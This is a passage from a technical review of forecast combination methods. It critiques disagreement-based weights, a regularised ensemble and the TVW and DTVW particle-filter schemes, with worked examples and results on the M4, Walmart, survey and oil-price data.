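4. Train XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees, to turn the shares into one score per model. The softmax function converts the scores into weights. The training looks for the weights that minimise the models' weighted errors, summed over all the series.
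5. For a new forecast, calculate the shares from the models' new forecasts and let the trained algorithm set the weights.

Kang and colleagues combined eight standard models, including exponential smoothing and a naive forecast that repeats the last value. These form 28 pairs. They wanted good prediction intervals as well as good point forecasts, so they calculated each pair's share separately for the upper and lower ends of the intervals, which gave 56 numbers per series.

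Dividing by the total makes series in different units comparable, but it also removes the overall amount of disagreement. Forecasts of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.20 produce the same shares as 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0, so they would get the same weights. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so the algorithm cannot learn that a model is more reliable when its forecast is above the others than when it is below them.

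Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, keep the overall amount of disagreement by dividing each pair's mean squared difference by the square of the series' average level. They apply the method to products such as spare parts, which may not sell for months. Many forecast errors for these products are exactly zero, so the error covariance matrix often has no inverse and the minimum-variance formula fails, but disagreement is still easy to calculate. Li and colleagues added nine features of the sales history and improved both point and quantile forecasts on two real data sets.

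### Results on the M4 series and on food sales

Kang and colleagues tested their weights on the M4 data and on the sales of a large North American food manufacturer. They scored point forecasts and 95% intervals separately, with lower scores being better for both. The point score was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average absolute error by that of a naive forecast over the series' history. The interval score, also scaled, penalises both width and outcomes outside the interval.

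| Weights | M4, MASE | M4, interval score | Food sales, MASE | Food sales, interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.904 | 17.51 | 0.956 | 8.51 |
| From 42 features of past data | 1.559 | 14.59 | 0.960 | 8.13 |
| From disagreement alone | 1.548 | 14.02 | 0.937 | 8.01 |
| From both | 1.551 | 14.03 | 0.937 | 7.92 |

On the M4 series, the disagreement weights had a MASE 19% lower than equal weights. But equal weights were easy to beat, because some of the eight models suit some series very badly. On hourly data, for example, equal weights had a MASE of 3.33 against 0.85 for the disagreement weights, probably because several of the models ignore the daily cycle. The difference was much smaller on monthly data, at 0.98 against 0.89.

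Weighting by disagreement beats weighting by the 42 features by less than 1%, and a test based on each method's average rank found no significant difference. Felici and Sudoso (2023), in *Optimizing accuracy and diversity*, reran the comparison on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series and again found no significant difference. The main advantage of disagreement is its simplicity: it is easier to calculate, and nobody has to choose the features.

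Using both sets of features gave significantly better ranks than either set alone, although the average MASE was slightly worse than with disagreement alone. This can happen because a few series with very large errors affect the average much more than they affect the ranks. The better ranks suggest that the disagreement between forecasts contains some information that the history does not.

The sales study is closer to the problem a company would face. It covered 955 combinations of product and location over 51 months. Kang and colleagues fitted the models to the first 27 months, trained the weights on the next 12 and tested them on the last 12. The disagreement weights beat equal weights by only 2% on MASE, and weights based on the 42 features did slightly worse than equal weights. But the study shows that the method can work with hundreds of series instead of tens of thousands. A forecaster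 with a single series, such as a central bank forecasting inflation, would have no comparable set of series to train on.

### A training objective without a reward for diversity

The training step chooses weights that

minimise Σ_n Σ_i w_i(D_n) × Err_ni

where D_n stands for the pattern of disagreement in series n and Err_ni is model i's own error on that series. This is a weighted average of individual errors, added up over the series. In the ambiguity decomposition, the combined MSE is such an average minus a disagreement term, and here the second term is missing. Kang and colleagues describe their method as "amplifying the diversity" of the models, but nothing in the objective does that. Disagreement helps to predict which model will do well and earns no reward in itself.

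The near-copies A and B and the outsider C show how the omission can reduce accuracy. If Err is the squared error, the training would favour A alone over equal weights, because A's MSE of 1.0 is below the three models' average MSE of 1.167. Yet the equally weighted combined forecast has an MSE of only 0.709. More generally, a weighted average of errors is lowest when all the weight goes to the model with the smallest error. With unlimited data, the method would therefore give most of the weight to one model, possibly a different one for each pattern of disagreement. In practice the weights stay spread out because the algorithm has too little data to separate the models that sharply.

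Felici and Sudoso raise the same objection to FFORMA, which has the same kind of objective, and train a neural network on the error of the combined forecast instead. They also tried adding an explicit penalty for correlated models,

γ w′Qw

where Q is the correlation matrix of the models' errors in the training data and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For A, B and C, the penalty alone would be smallest with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.49. It pulls weight away from the near-copies without regard to accuracy, which the rest of the objective has to protect.

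The table gives their results on the M4 series and California traffic flows. The score averages two error measures, each relative to a naive forecast, and lower is better.

| Series | Network without the penalty | With the penalty | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 yearly | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.794 |
| M4 quarterly | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| M4 monthly | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.846 |
| Traffic, daily | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.771 |
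| Traffic, hourly | 0.422 | 0.421 | 0.411 |

The penalty improved every score, but by less than 1%. A small gain is roughly what one would expect, because an objective that scores the combined forecast already favours forecasts whose errors cancel.

The full method adds a second branch to the network, whose output scales the scores from the first. Felici and Sudoso train this branch to recognise sets of models that are both accurate and different from one another. The gains are larger, but much of the improvement comes from the extra branch itself. When they kept the branch but dropped this training, the scores were 0.800, 0.840, 0.853, 0.773 and 0.414. The training therefore improves the scores by only 0.002 to 0.007, and some of that may come from accuracy rather than diversity.

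### The regularised ensemble

Su and colleagues don't train on a large collection of series. They calculate new weights on each occasion from the forecasts in front of them and a summary of each forecaster's record. The weights solve

minimise g( Σ_i w_i² (f_i − m)² ) + λ Φ(w), subject to w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

Here m is the simple mean of the current forecasts, and g either takes the logarithm of its input or leaves it unchanged. The penalty Φ grows as the weights move away from the prior weights s_i, which reflect past performance. The number λ sets how much past performance counts relative to the current forecasts.

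The first term is meant to approximate the variance of the combined forecast. If the forecasts are independent, that variance is the sum of w_i² times the variance of each forecast. Su and colleagues replace each variance with a single number, the forecast's squared distance from today's mean. Without this substitution, equal weights would minimise the sum, because they also assume that all the forecasts come from the same distribution and so have the same variance. Moving weight towards the centre can still help if the distribution has heavy tails, since an occasional extreme forecast then badly distorts a simple mean.

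When g leaves its input unchanged and Φ is the sum of (w_i − s_i)², the solution is

w_i = (c + λs_i) / (λ + (f_i − m)²)

with c chosen so that the weights sum to one. As λ approaches zero, each weight becomes proportional to one over the squared distance from the mean. As λ grows, the weights approach the prior weights.

Suppose three forecasters predict 2.0, 2.2 and 3.5, for a mean of 2.57. The third has the best record, so the prior weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

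| λ | Weights on 2.0, 2.2, 3.5 | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (no prior) | 0.27, 0.64, 0.10 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.30, 0.38, 0.32 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 | 2.90 |
| Very large (prior only) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 2.94 |

Without the prior, the forecast of 2.2 gets more than twice the weight of the forecast of 2.0, although they are only 0.2 apart. The outlying forecast causes this by pulling the mean up towards 2.2. If two forecasts agree, a distant third gets a weight of about 1/9 whether it is 10 or 1,000, so a typing error could ruin the combined forecast. Larger groups are much better protected. If 14 of 15 forecasts agree, the outlier's weight is about 0.04%, compared with 6.7% under equal weights.

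### The Bayesian derivation

Su and colleagues also derive the objective from a Bayesian model. In its simplest version, the steps are:

1. Give the weights a prior distribution that carries past performance. It is either a Dirichlet distribution, which covers positive weights that sum to one and here has its peak at the s_i, or a normal distribution centred on the s_i. In both cases a larger λ makes the prior narrower.
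2. Given the weights, treat the outcome as normal around the combined forecast, with variance σ² + Σ_i w_i² (f_i − m)².
3. Write down the logarithm of the posterior density of the weights. This depends on the outcome, which nobody knows yet.
4. Average that logarithm over the outcomes that the model itself predicts under those weights, and choose the weights that make the average largest.

The fourth step averages the term that measures the outcome's distance from the combined forecast, which gives a constant. This leaves −½ log(σ² + Σ_i w_i² (f_i − m)²) plus the logarithm of the prior. The Dirichlet prior becomes the penalty Σ_i s_i log(1/w_i), and the normal prior becomes the squared penalty used in the example. The derivation shows where the logarithm comes from. Other assumptions about the outcome's variance lead to other versions of g.

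It gives less support for lowering the weight of outlying forecasts. In this model, the current forecasts alone carry no information about the weights, so Bayes' theorem alone would leave the weights at their prior until the outcome arrived. The weights change earlier because the fourth step judges each set of weights on outcomes predicted with those same weights. Apart from the effect of the prior, this step selects the weights that give the narrowest predicted distribution, which isn't necessarily an accurate one. The case for the method therefore has to rest mostly on its results.

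### Results on Walmart sales and the US economy

The prior weights in both tests are calculated from past errors using the common-correlation rule of Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick. Su and colleagues choose λ by trying a range of values on recent periods and keeping the one with the smallest errors. Their final forecast is the average of the forecasts from six versions of the method, which use different choices of g and Φ.

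The first test uses teams' forecasts from the M5 competition for 154 series of Walmart sales, ranging from single departments in a store to the whole company. Each team forecast 28 days. Su and colleagues set the weights using the first 21 days and scored the forecasts on the last seven. The second test uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025, with a window of 16 quarters before each forecast. Forecasters join and leave this survey, but the method needs only a summary of each one's record, so gaps matter less than they would for a method that needs a full covariance matrix.

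The table shows scaled RMSEs, where each RMSE is divided by the RMSE of a naive forecast over an earlier period. The trimmed mean drops the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of forecasts and averages the rest.

| Forecast | Regularised ensemble | Equal weights | Trimmed mean | Common-correlation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart sales, top 15 teams | 0.335 | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.343 |
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.566 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.623 |
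| GDP growth, next quarter | 1.541 | 1.597 | 1.593 | 1.584 |
| Change in unemployment, current quarter | 0.751 | 0.814 | 0.829 | 0.963 |
| Change in unemployment, next quarter | 2.574 | 2.713 | 2.665 | 2.578 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.797 |
| Inflation, next quarter | 1.194 | 1.197 | 1.197 | 1.205 |

The regularised ensemble beat equal weights in every row, by between 0.3% and 8%. For Walmart, weighting by past performance alone produced half of the gain. Of the other methods tested, only a regression on past forecasts beat the regularised ensemble in any row, scoring 2.521 for next-quarter unemployment. It was far worse than equal weights in almost every other row.

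The Walmart test is weaker than it looks because it covers a single week and Su and colleagues picked the teams by their final competition ranking, which reflects the same 28 days, including the test week. A company could not have picked those teams in advance, but every method used the same teams, so the comparison between methods is still informative. The method also did best whether it combined the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 teams, and its advantage over equal weights was largest with 50, at 0.345 against 0.368.

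The survey covers about a hundred quarters and is the better evidence, but its errors vary a lot. For current-quarter GDP growth, the standard deviation of the errors across quarters is 0.51, while the gain over equal weights is 0.034. The period also includes the pandemic, and a few extreme quarters can dominate an RMSE.

The trimmed mean, which removes extreme forecasts, was within 2% of equal weights in every row and sometimes worse, so the treatment of outliers alone is unlikely to explain the ensemble's gains. Combining past performance with current forecasts probably matters more, since the ensemble beat every method that used only one of them for current-quarter GDP growth and inflation.

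### When distance from the mean should lower a weight, and when it should raise it

The regularised ensemble gives less weight to forecasts far from the mean, while DTVW, a Bayesian scheme with time-varying weights and a diversity term, gives them more. Either approach can be right, depending on why a forecast is far from the mean.

If the forecaster knows the error covariances and the errors are normal, the distance between the current forecasts should not affect their weights. In Winkler's model, the minimum-variance weights are the same whether the forecasts are 0.1 or 10 apart. Distance becomes informative when the size of the errors varies from one occasion to the next, because a large gap then suggests that at least one forecast has an unusually large error. The forecaster still has to judge which forecast that is more likely to be.

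Suppose A and B are exact copies, so together they amount to one forecast. Normally their shared error and C's error are independent and each has a variance of 1. Occasionally one side blunders, and the variance of its error rises to 9. Bayes' theorem then gives the weight that C should get, with the rest going to A and B together:

| Chance of a blunder | C's weight if the gap is 1 | C's weight if the gap is 5 |
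|---|---|---|
| C 10%, A and B 2% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| C 6%, A and B 6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C 2%, A and B 10% | 0.52 | 0.74 |

In the first case, a large gap most likely means that C is wrong, so its weight should fall. C might be a careless survey respondent or a model with a data error. In the last case, the gap most likely means that the copies share a mistake, such as an outdated input, so C's weight should rise. The agreement between A and B is not evidence that they are right, so it doesn't matter that they outnumber C.

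Agreement among forecasts is evidence of accuracy when the forecasts are independent. If A and B had separate data and methods, C could be right only if both of them had missed by a similar amount in the same direction, which would be unlikely. Su and colleagues assume that forecasts are independent and centred on the expected outcome. This allows for an unforeseeable event that affects everyone's error, but not for a mistake that only some of the forecasters share.

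The original example shows how much depends on this. A and B are near-copies there, so without a prior the regularised ensemble would usually give C a weight of about 1/9. With weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, the results are:

| Error correlation of C with A and B | MSE with C at 1/9 | MSE with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.837 | 0.709 |
| 0.8 | 0.982 | 1.035 |

When the correlation is 0.2, C's errors offset much of A's and B's, so lowering C's weight makes the combined forecast less accurate. At 0.8, all three share most of their error, and C differs mainly in its own additional error. Elliott found that correlations among professional GDP forecasters are mostly close to one, which may be why pulling weight towards the centre did no harm in the survey. It would be riskier with climate models, where a large group of models can be in the centre because they share a popular piece of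 code.

A forecaster who suspects that some forecasts are near-copies can average them first and then apply the ensemble to the groups. In the example, this leaves two forecasts, C and the average of A and B. Two forecasts are always equally far from their mean, so without a prior each gets a weight of one half. The resulting MSE is 0.741 if the correlation is 0.2 and 1.109 if it is 0.8. Grouping removes the double counting, but the forecaster still can't tell from today's forecasts which group is more likely to be wrong, and has to judge that from their past records or from knowledge of how the forecasts are made.

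Kang and colleagues' method learns from data whether a model's distance from the others should raise or lower its weight. If a model has tended to be right when it stood apart, the algorithm can give it more weight in that situation, and it can give less to a model that has tended to be wrong. But it needs hundreds of comparable series to learn this, and its training objective still doesn't account for whether the models' errors cancel.

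## Bayesian time-varying weights with a diversity term

DTVW, which favours forecasts far from the mean, extends an earlier scheme called time-varying weights (TVW). Both schemes treat the weights as unknown quantities that change over time, and re-estimate them whenever a new outcome arrives. TVW does not take into account how much the forecasts differ. Billio, Casarin and colleagues set it out in *Time-varying Combinations of Predictive Densities using Nonlinear Filtering*, a 2012 working paper that became a journal article in 2013. Luo and colleagues added the diversity term in 2025.

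### How TVW works

In TVW every model has a hidden score, x_k, which takes a random step each period:

x_k,t = x_k,t−1 + noise

The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

w_k,t = exp(x_k,t) / Σ_j exp(x_j,t)

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. A model whose score is 1.0 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its weight. Larger noise lets the weights move faster. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per period, the gap between two scores typically changes by 0.14 in one period and by 1.4 in a hundred. The idea of randomly drifting weights is older than TVW. Aastveit and colleagues trace it to a 2002 paper by Terui and van Dijk on point forecasts.

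To estimate the scores from outcomes, TVW assumes that each outcome is normally distributed around the weighted average of the models' forecasts. The variance of this distribution reflects what the weighted average does not explain. Billio and colleagues interpret large leftover errors as a sign that the list of models is incomplete. For US GDP growth, these errors were largest in the 1970s, the early 1980s and the financial crisis at the end of their sample.

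When the models issue distributions, TVW draws a value from each and averages them, so the result is not a linear pool. Suppose two models issue normal distributions with means 0 and 4 and variances of 1. With equal weights, a linear pool has two peaks and a variance of 5. The average of one independent draw from each model has a single peak at 2 and a variance of 0.5. TVW then adds the variance of the leftover error.

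Unlike BMA, which scores each model on its own record, TVW scores a set of weights by how well the combined forecast would have done. A model can therefore gain weight because its errors offset those of the others, as in an optimal prediction pool. But if all scores start equal, models that are near-copies of each other start with too much total weight, and only the outcomes can correct this.

Billio and colleagues tested TVW on simulated series of 100 observations. When the list contained the true model and two models with the wrong average level, the weight on the true model went to nearly one. When all three models had the same average level, the weights stayed very uncertain. In a third test, the true process changed halfway, and the weight moved from the model that fitted the first half to the one that fitted the second.

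They also added a "learning" version, which lowers a model's score when its recent squared errors rise. It averages those errors over the last τ periods, with weights that decline by a factor λ each period, and subtracts the latest change in that average from the score. This version could distinguish models with the same average level, which plain TVW could not.

Neither version uses the relationships between the models' current forecasts. Billio and colleagues point out that a forecaster could add such information, for example the correlation between the forecasts, because it is available before the outcome. DTVW takes a similar approach but uses disagreement instead of correlation.

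### The added term

In DTVW the score follows a regression:

x_k,t = θ0 + θ1 x_k,t−1 + θ2 div_k,t + noise

The term div_k,t measures how much model k's forecast differs from the others. The parameter θ1 determines how much of the previous score carries over, and θ2 determines how strongly diversity affects the new score. With θ0 = 0, θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 0, the formula reduces to TVW. All the models share these three parameters.

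Luo and colleagues estimate the θs along with the scores. Each θ comes from an unrestricted number α that drifts at random, and an S-shaped function squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

θ = 2/(1 + exp(−α)) − 1

An α of 0 gives a θ of 0, an α of 2 gives 0.76, and an α of 9 gives 0.9998. The curve is nearly flat once α exceeds about 5, so large changes in α above that have almost no effect on the weights, and the outcomes contain little information about α.

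The intercept θ0 doesn't affect the weights, because it adds the same amount to every model's score and softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues found that its estimate stayed near zero while its interval gradually widened, as expected when the data provide no information about a parameter.

### What the diversity measure rewards

For K models with forecasts f_1 to f_K, the measure is

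div_k = Σ_i (f_k − f_i)² / Σ_i Σ_j (f_i − f_j)²

It is half the sum of model k's pairwise shares in the method of Kang and colleagues. A simpler form shows what it responds to. Write m for the plain mean of the forecasts and S for the sum of their squared distances from m. The numerator equals K(f_k − m)² + S, because the cross terms cancel, and the denominator equals 2KS. Dividing gives

div_k = 1/(2K) + (f_k − m)² / (2S)

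The first part is the same for every model, and the second depends only on the model's squared distance from the mean, so the measure ranks models by that distance. For forecasts of 2.0, 2.2 and 3.5, the values are 0.29, 0.22 and 0.49.

The values always sum to one, and none can exceed one half. A model's value is one half when all the other models agree and it differs from them. With two models, both are equally far from the mean, so each always gets one half. The diversity term then adds the same amount to both scores and has no effect, so DTVW can differ from a version of TVW with an estimated θ1 only with at least three models.

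Luo and colleagues write that the term penalises redundant models. It does so when the near-copies are close to the mean, as they often are when they form the majority, but not always when they are far from it. If the forecasts are 1.0, 1.0, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, the two identical forecasts each have a diversity of 0.25, while the other three have 0.14, 0.17 and 0.20. Each copy therefore gets more credit than any of the three models that reached similar forecasts independently.

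Luo and colleagues use the same symbol for a model's forecast and for a draw from its distribution, which also makes the diversity measure ambiguous for density forecasts. If the measure uses draws rather than means, a model with a wide distribution will tend to have a higher diversity simply because it is less certain.

### One cycle of the particle filter

Because of the softmax function, no formula gives the distribution of the scores after an outcome. Both schemes approximate it with a particle filter, also known as sequential Monte Carlo. The filter keeps a large number of guesses, called particles, and favours those that fit the outcomes. In DTVW a particle is one complete guess: a score for every model and a value for each θ. A cycle runs as follows:

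1. Collect the models' new forecasts and calculate each model's diversity.
2. Move every particle. Its αs take a random step, which gives new θs, and the regression with fresh noise gives new scores.
3. Turn each particle's scores into weights, and average over the particles to get the weights for the forecast.
4. When the outcome arrives, multiply each particle's importance by the density that its combined forecast gave to the outcome, and rescale so that the importances sum to one.
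5. If a few particles now have nearly all the importance, resample, which means drawing a new set in which good particles appear several times and poor ones vanish.

Real applications use a thousand particles or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the forecasts are again 2.0, 2.2 and 3.5, all the old scores are zero, and every particle has θ1 = θ2 = 0.9. Diversity adds 0.26, 0.20 and 0.45 to the three scores. Particle 1 gets no noise. In particle 2 the noise raises the first model's score by 0.8 and lowers the third's by 0.8, and in particle 3 it does the reverse. The outcome is 2.1, and the leftover error has a standard deviation of 0.5.

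| Particle | Weights on 2.0, 2.2, 3.5 | Combined forecast | Importance after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32, 0.30, 0.38 | 2.63 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 2.27 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.11, 0.23, 0.66 | 3.03 | 0.10 |

Before the outcome is known, the particles count equally. The average weights are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.40, and the combined forecast is 2.65. The diversity term raises it from the plain mean of 2.57 towards the outlier. After the outcome, particle 2 counts most, and the average weights become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28. The next period starts from these weights.

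The θs change by the same process of survival. A particle with a high θ2 gives more weight to outlying forecasts. If those forecasts keep turning out right, such particles gain importance and the average θ2 rises. If they keep turning out wrong, the average should fall, and it can become negative.

Filtering whole distributions takes a lot of computing, because Billio and colleagues run a separate filter for each set of draws from the models' densities. *Parallel Sequential Monte Carlo for Efficient Density Combination* (Casarin, Grassi and colleagues, 2015) presents a MATLAB toolbox for TVW that runs these filters on a graphics card. For a simulated series with three models and 1,000 particles per filter, the toolbox cut the time from over three hours on an older processor to about 12 minutes.

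### Two simulations

Luo and colleagues first reran one of the TVW simulations, with the true model and two biased ones. The true model has a long-run average of 0.25, and the biased models have averages of 0.375 and 0.556. At those averages, the three models' diversities are about 0.38, 0.17 and 0.44, respectively. The prior therefore favors the worst model, which has the highest diversity, and the data have to outweigh it.

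They did so quickly, and the weight on the true model reached one sooner under DTVW than under TVW. The gain in accuracy was small, with an RMSE of 0.063 for DTVW and 0.064 for TVW, compared with 0.060 for the true model alone. Luo and colleagues also ran what they call adaptive TVW, which has an estimated θ1 but no diversity term, and its RMSE was also 0.064.

The positions of the models probably explain the faster learning. The chosen starting values put θ1 and θ2 very close to 1, so the diversity term accumulates over time. After 20 periods, this term alone would favour the true model over the middle one by about 73 to 1, and the worst model over the true one by only about 3 to 1. The worst model's forecasts are off by six standard deviations of the noise, so it hardly needs a penalty. The middle model's forecasts are off by only two and a half, which makes it harder to rule out, and the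 diversity measure happens to penalise it because it lies between the other two. If the middle model had been the true one, the same term would have shifted weight towards both wrong models.

In the second simulation, the outcome follows a strongly non-linear process with a built-in cycle, and each of the six models gets part of the equation wrong. The table gives the scores, with the log score negated so that lower is better in every column.

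| Forecast | RMSE | Negative log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each measure | 8.081 | 3.992 | 4.901 |
| TVW | 7.742 | 2.980 | 4.455 |
| DTVW | 7.554 | 2.533 | 3.984 |

DTVW improved on TVW by 2.4% in RMSE and 10.6% in CRPS. TVW put most of the weight on the model with the lowest RMSE, while DTVW also gave a fairly large weight to a second model, which had the best log score and CRPS. Luo and colleagues credit the diversity term for this, but they did not run adaptive TVW here, so the result does not separate the effect of diversity from that of the estimated θ1. They also left out equal weights, the obvious benchmark for a set of six imperfect models.

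### Oil prices

The largest test uses the monthly price that US refiners paid for imported crude oil, adjusted for inflation. Luo and colleagues combined five models. One uses the prices of industrial raw materials, one uses oil futures, two use the gap between fuel and crude prices, and the last is a vector autoregression (VAR). They fitted the models to data from 1973 to 1991 and forecast from 1992 to August 2024. In the table, "No change" is a forecast that repeats the last price. The BMA weights use only the previous 24 months.

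| Measure | No change | Equal weights | BMA, 24 months | TVW | DTVW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, 1 month ahead | 2.331 | 2.235 | 2.145 | 1.507 | 1.337 |
| RMSE, 3 months ahead | 4.530 | 4.371 | 4.224 | 3.404 | 3.032 |
| RMSE, 6 months ahead | 6.569 | 6.413 | 6.271 | 5.218 | 4.682 |
| CRPS, 1 month ahead | 1.131 | 1.230 | 1.135 | 0.598 | 0.511 |
| CRPS, 3 months ahead | 2.006 | 2.180 | 1.938 | 1.093 | 0.898 |
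| CRPS, 6 months ahead | 2.857 | 3.159 | 2.762 | 1.568 | 1.284 |

One month ahead, TVW's RMSE is 33% below that of equal weights and DTVW's is 40% below. DTVW beats TVW by 10 to 11% in RMSE and by 15 to 18% in CRPS. Luo and colleagues also report improvements of 24 to 34% in the log score, but these percentages have no fixed meaning because they depend on the unit of the oil price. The difference in log score is easier to interpret. It is 0.206 one month ahead, so DTVW typically gave the outcome about 23% more probability density than TVW did.

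Luo and colleagues tested each method against the no-change forecast, and the difference for DTVW was statistically significant at the 1% level on every measure. These tests do not establish that DTVW is better than TVW, because they do not compare the two directly.

The density benchmark is also weaker than it should be. One month ahead, the five models average 1.137 on CRPS and 1.947 on the negative log score. Equal weights do worse on both, with a CRPS of 1.230 in the table and a negative log score of 2.988 in the paper. A linear pool never scores worse than its members' average on either measure, so the equal-weights densities cannot come from a linear pool. They may be averages of draws, which are too narrow when the models share most of their error. A linear pool would have scored better, although still far worse than TVW or DTVW.

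TVW and DTVW made relatively weak point forecasts in 2008–09, when the oil price collapsed. One month ahead, the raw-materials model and the VAR did much better than the no-change forecast, which helped equal weights and BMA. TVW and DTVW lost some of their lead at that horizon, and more of it three and six months ahead. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that builds up over longer horizons. The non-negative weights may also have contributed, because they prevent the combined forecast from following a price that falls below every model's forecast.

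The density scores show no such break. The 95% intervals contained the price throughout the collapse, even though DTVW's were narrower than TVW's. DTVW's weights also moved sensibly over longer periods, with the VAR getting more weight in 2003–2008, when it forecast well, than in the calmer years from 2009 to 2014, when it forecast badly.

### US inflation and GDP growth

For the second application, Luo and colleagues reused the data and the six models from Billio and colleagues. The models forecast US inflation and GDP growth one quarter ahead, from 1970 to 2009. Some have fixed coefficients, some switch between two regimes, and some have coefficients that drift.

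| Measure | Best single model | Equal weights | BMA, rolling window | TVW | DTVW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, RMSE | 0.371 | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.252 | 0.227 |
| Inflation, CRPS | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.106 | 0.088 |
| GDP growth, RMSE | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.851 | 0.628 | 0.619 |

DTVW's gains over equal weights are again large, at 42% for inflation and 28% for GDP growth. It gains 10% over TVW for inflation but only 1.4% for GDP growth, and its CRPS for GDP growth is slightly worse than TVW's.

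The TVW figures are close to the original ones. Billio and colleagues reported RMSEs of 0.260 for inflation and 0.649 for GDP growth, compared with 0.370 and 0.852 for BMA and 0.367 and 0.844 for an optimal prediction pool. Equal weights did worse than all of these. The learning version had nearly the same RMSEs, 0.262 and 0.648. They also found that the weights were extremely uncertain and warned against judging a model's importance from its average weight alone.

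### How much the diversity term can move the weights

The gain of DTVW over TVW in the oil study looks too large to come from diversity. Luo and colleagues started that study with α values of −3 and 4.5, which correspond to a θ1 of about −0.91 and a θ2 of about 0.98. If the diversities stay constant and nothing else moves the scores, each score settles at

θ2 div_k / (1 − θ1) = 0.51 × div_k

The effect is largest when one model stands apart. If four of the five models agree exactly, the fifth has a diversity of 0.5 and the others have 0.125 each. The difference in scores is then 0.51 × 0.375 = 0.19, so the outlier gets about 21% more weight than each of the others. No arrangement of five forecasts produces a difference in weight above 22%. In the macroeconomic study, with six models and starting values of −2 and 9, an outlier would get about 25% more weight.

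A 21% advantage changes the forecast very little. The outlier's weight rises from 20% to 23%, and the combined forecast moves towards it by about 4% of the outlier's distance from the plain mean. The oil models' forecasts are so close together that this shift is less than 0.05 on average, while DTVW's RMSE is 0.17 lower than TVW's. The rest of the improvement has to come from something other than a steady shift towards outliers, such as the estimated θ1 or the choice of starting values. Running adaptive TVW on the oil prices would have helped to identify the source, but Luo and colleagues report it only for the first simulation.

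The negative θ1 is itself peculiar. If a model's score is 1.0 above another's this month, the regression puts it 0.91 below the other next month, before adding diversity and noise. The diversity effect also alternates. If the models start with equal scores, the outlier's advantage would be 44% in the first month, 4% in the second and 40% in the third, and would only gradually settle at 21%. Luo and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that the method discounts historical signals when no model is true. That would justify a θ1 near zero, but it is harder to see why a good month should count against a model in the next one.

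They also cite θ2 staying positive in every application as evidence that diversity matters. The starting values make this less informative, since an α of 9 would have to fall a long way before θ2 changed noticeably. Better evidence comes from a run on the oil prices in which both αs started at zero, and the α for diversity still rose while the other still turned negative. In the first simulation, by contrast, the α for diversity stayed close to zero and the one for the last score rose quickly. The oil data do seem to support a positive θ2, but a positive coefficient can have only a small effect on the weights.

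### Starting values chosen by search

Luo and colleagues say that the starting values of the αs significantly affect performance, and they chose these values by grid search. For oil, they first tried 121 pairs between −10 and 10, then 225 pairs on a finer grid around the most promising region, and kept the pair with the lowest CRPS. They describe no separate tuning period. If the search used the same months as the final comparison, the reported scores are too good, because nobody in 1992 could have known which pair would do best over the next 32 years.

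This matters more the noisier the search was. A particle filter gives slightly different results each time it runs, so the lowest of some 350 scores is partly luck. The CRPS did not change smoothly over the grid for oil or for the second simulation. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a complex forecasting problem, but random variation between runs would look similar.

In the macroeconomic application, Luo and colleagues' search used only the CRPS for inflation. DTVW's RMSE was 10% lower than TVW's for inflation and 1.4% lower for GDP growth. They attribute DTVW's slightly worse CRPS for GDP growth to tuning on inflation. The two series differ in other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect if much of the gain came from the search.

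Billio and colleagues also used a grid search, and chose λ = 0.95 and τ = 9 for the learning version based on its RMSE for GDP growth. This tuning affects their main result much less, because plain TVW has neither parameter and did equally well.

### Whether the forecasts use the outcome

Tuning cannot explain why plain TVW beats every conventional method by a quarter to a third. A more serious possible explanation is the order of steps in the algorithm that Luo and colleagues print. It moves the particles, updates their importance with the outcome for period t, resamples if necessary, and only then predicts that outcome with the particles' average weights. In the cycle described earlier, the forecast comes before the update.

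The order matters whenever the filter resamples, because particles that fitted the outcome then appear more often and their average already reflects the number it is supposed to predict. In the example with three particles, the genuine forecast is 2.65, which misses the outcome of 2.1 by 0.55. The average after resampling would be about 2.47, which misses by only 0.37. In periods without resampling, the printed formula is a plain average that does not use the updated importances, so the latest outcome does not affect it. But the filter resamples when a few particles fit the outcome much better than the rest, which is when knowing the outcome helps most.

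This is a reading of the printed steps, and the program behind the results may work differently. However, the equations that Casarin and colleagues print for the TVW toolbox follow a similar order, in which the forecast for the next period uses particle importances that already include that period's outcome. Three of the four people who developed TVW also co-wrote the toolbox. The original paper by Billio and colleagues correctly bases the forecast on importances from before the outcome. If the code used for the comparisons updates the importances before forecasting, it inflates the gains of both TVW and DTVW but does not help equal weights or BMA.

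The size of the gains in the oil study adds to the suspicion. Both schemes use positive weights that sum to one, so their point forecasts must stay within the range of the five models' forecasts, and that range was narrow. One month ahead, the models' average MSE is 5.32 and the MSE of equal weights is 5.00. By the ambiguity decomposition, the difference of 0.33 is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their plain mean, so a typical forecast was about 0.57 from that mean.

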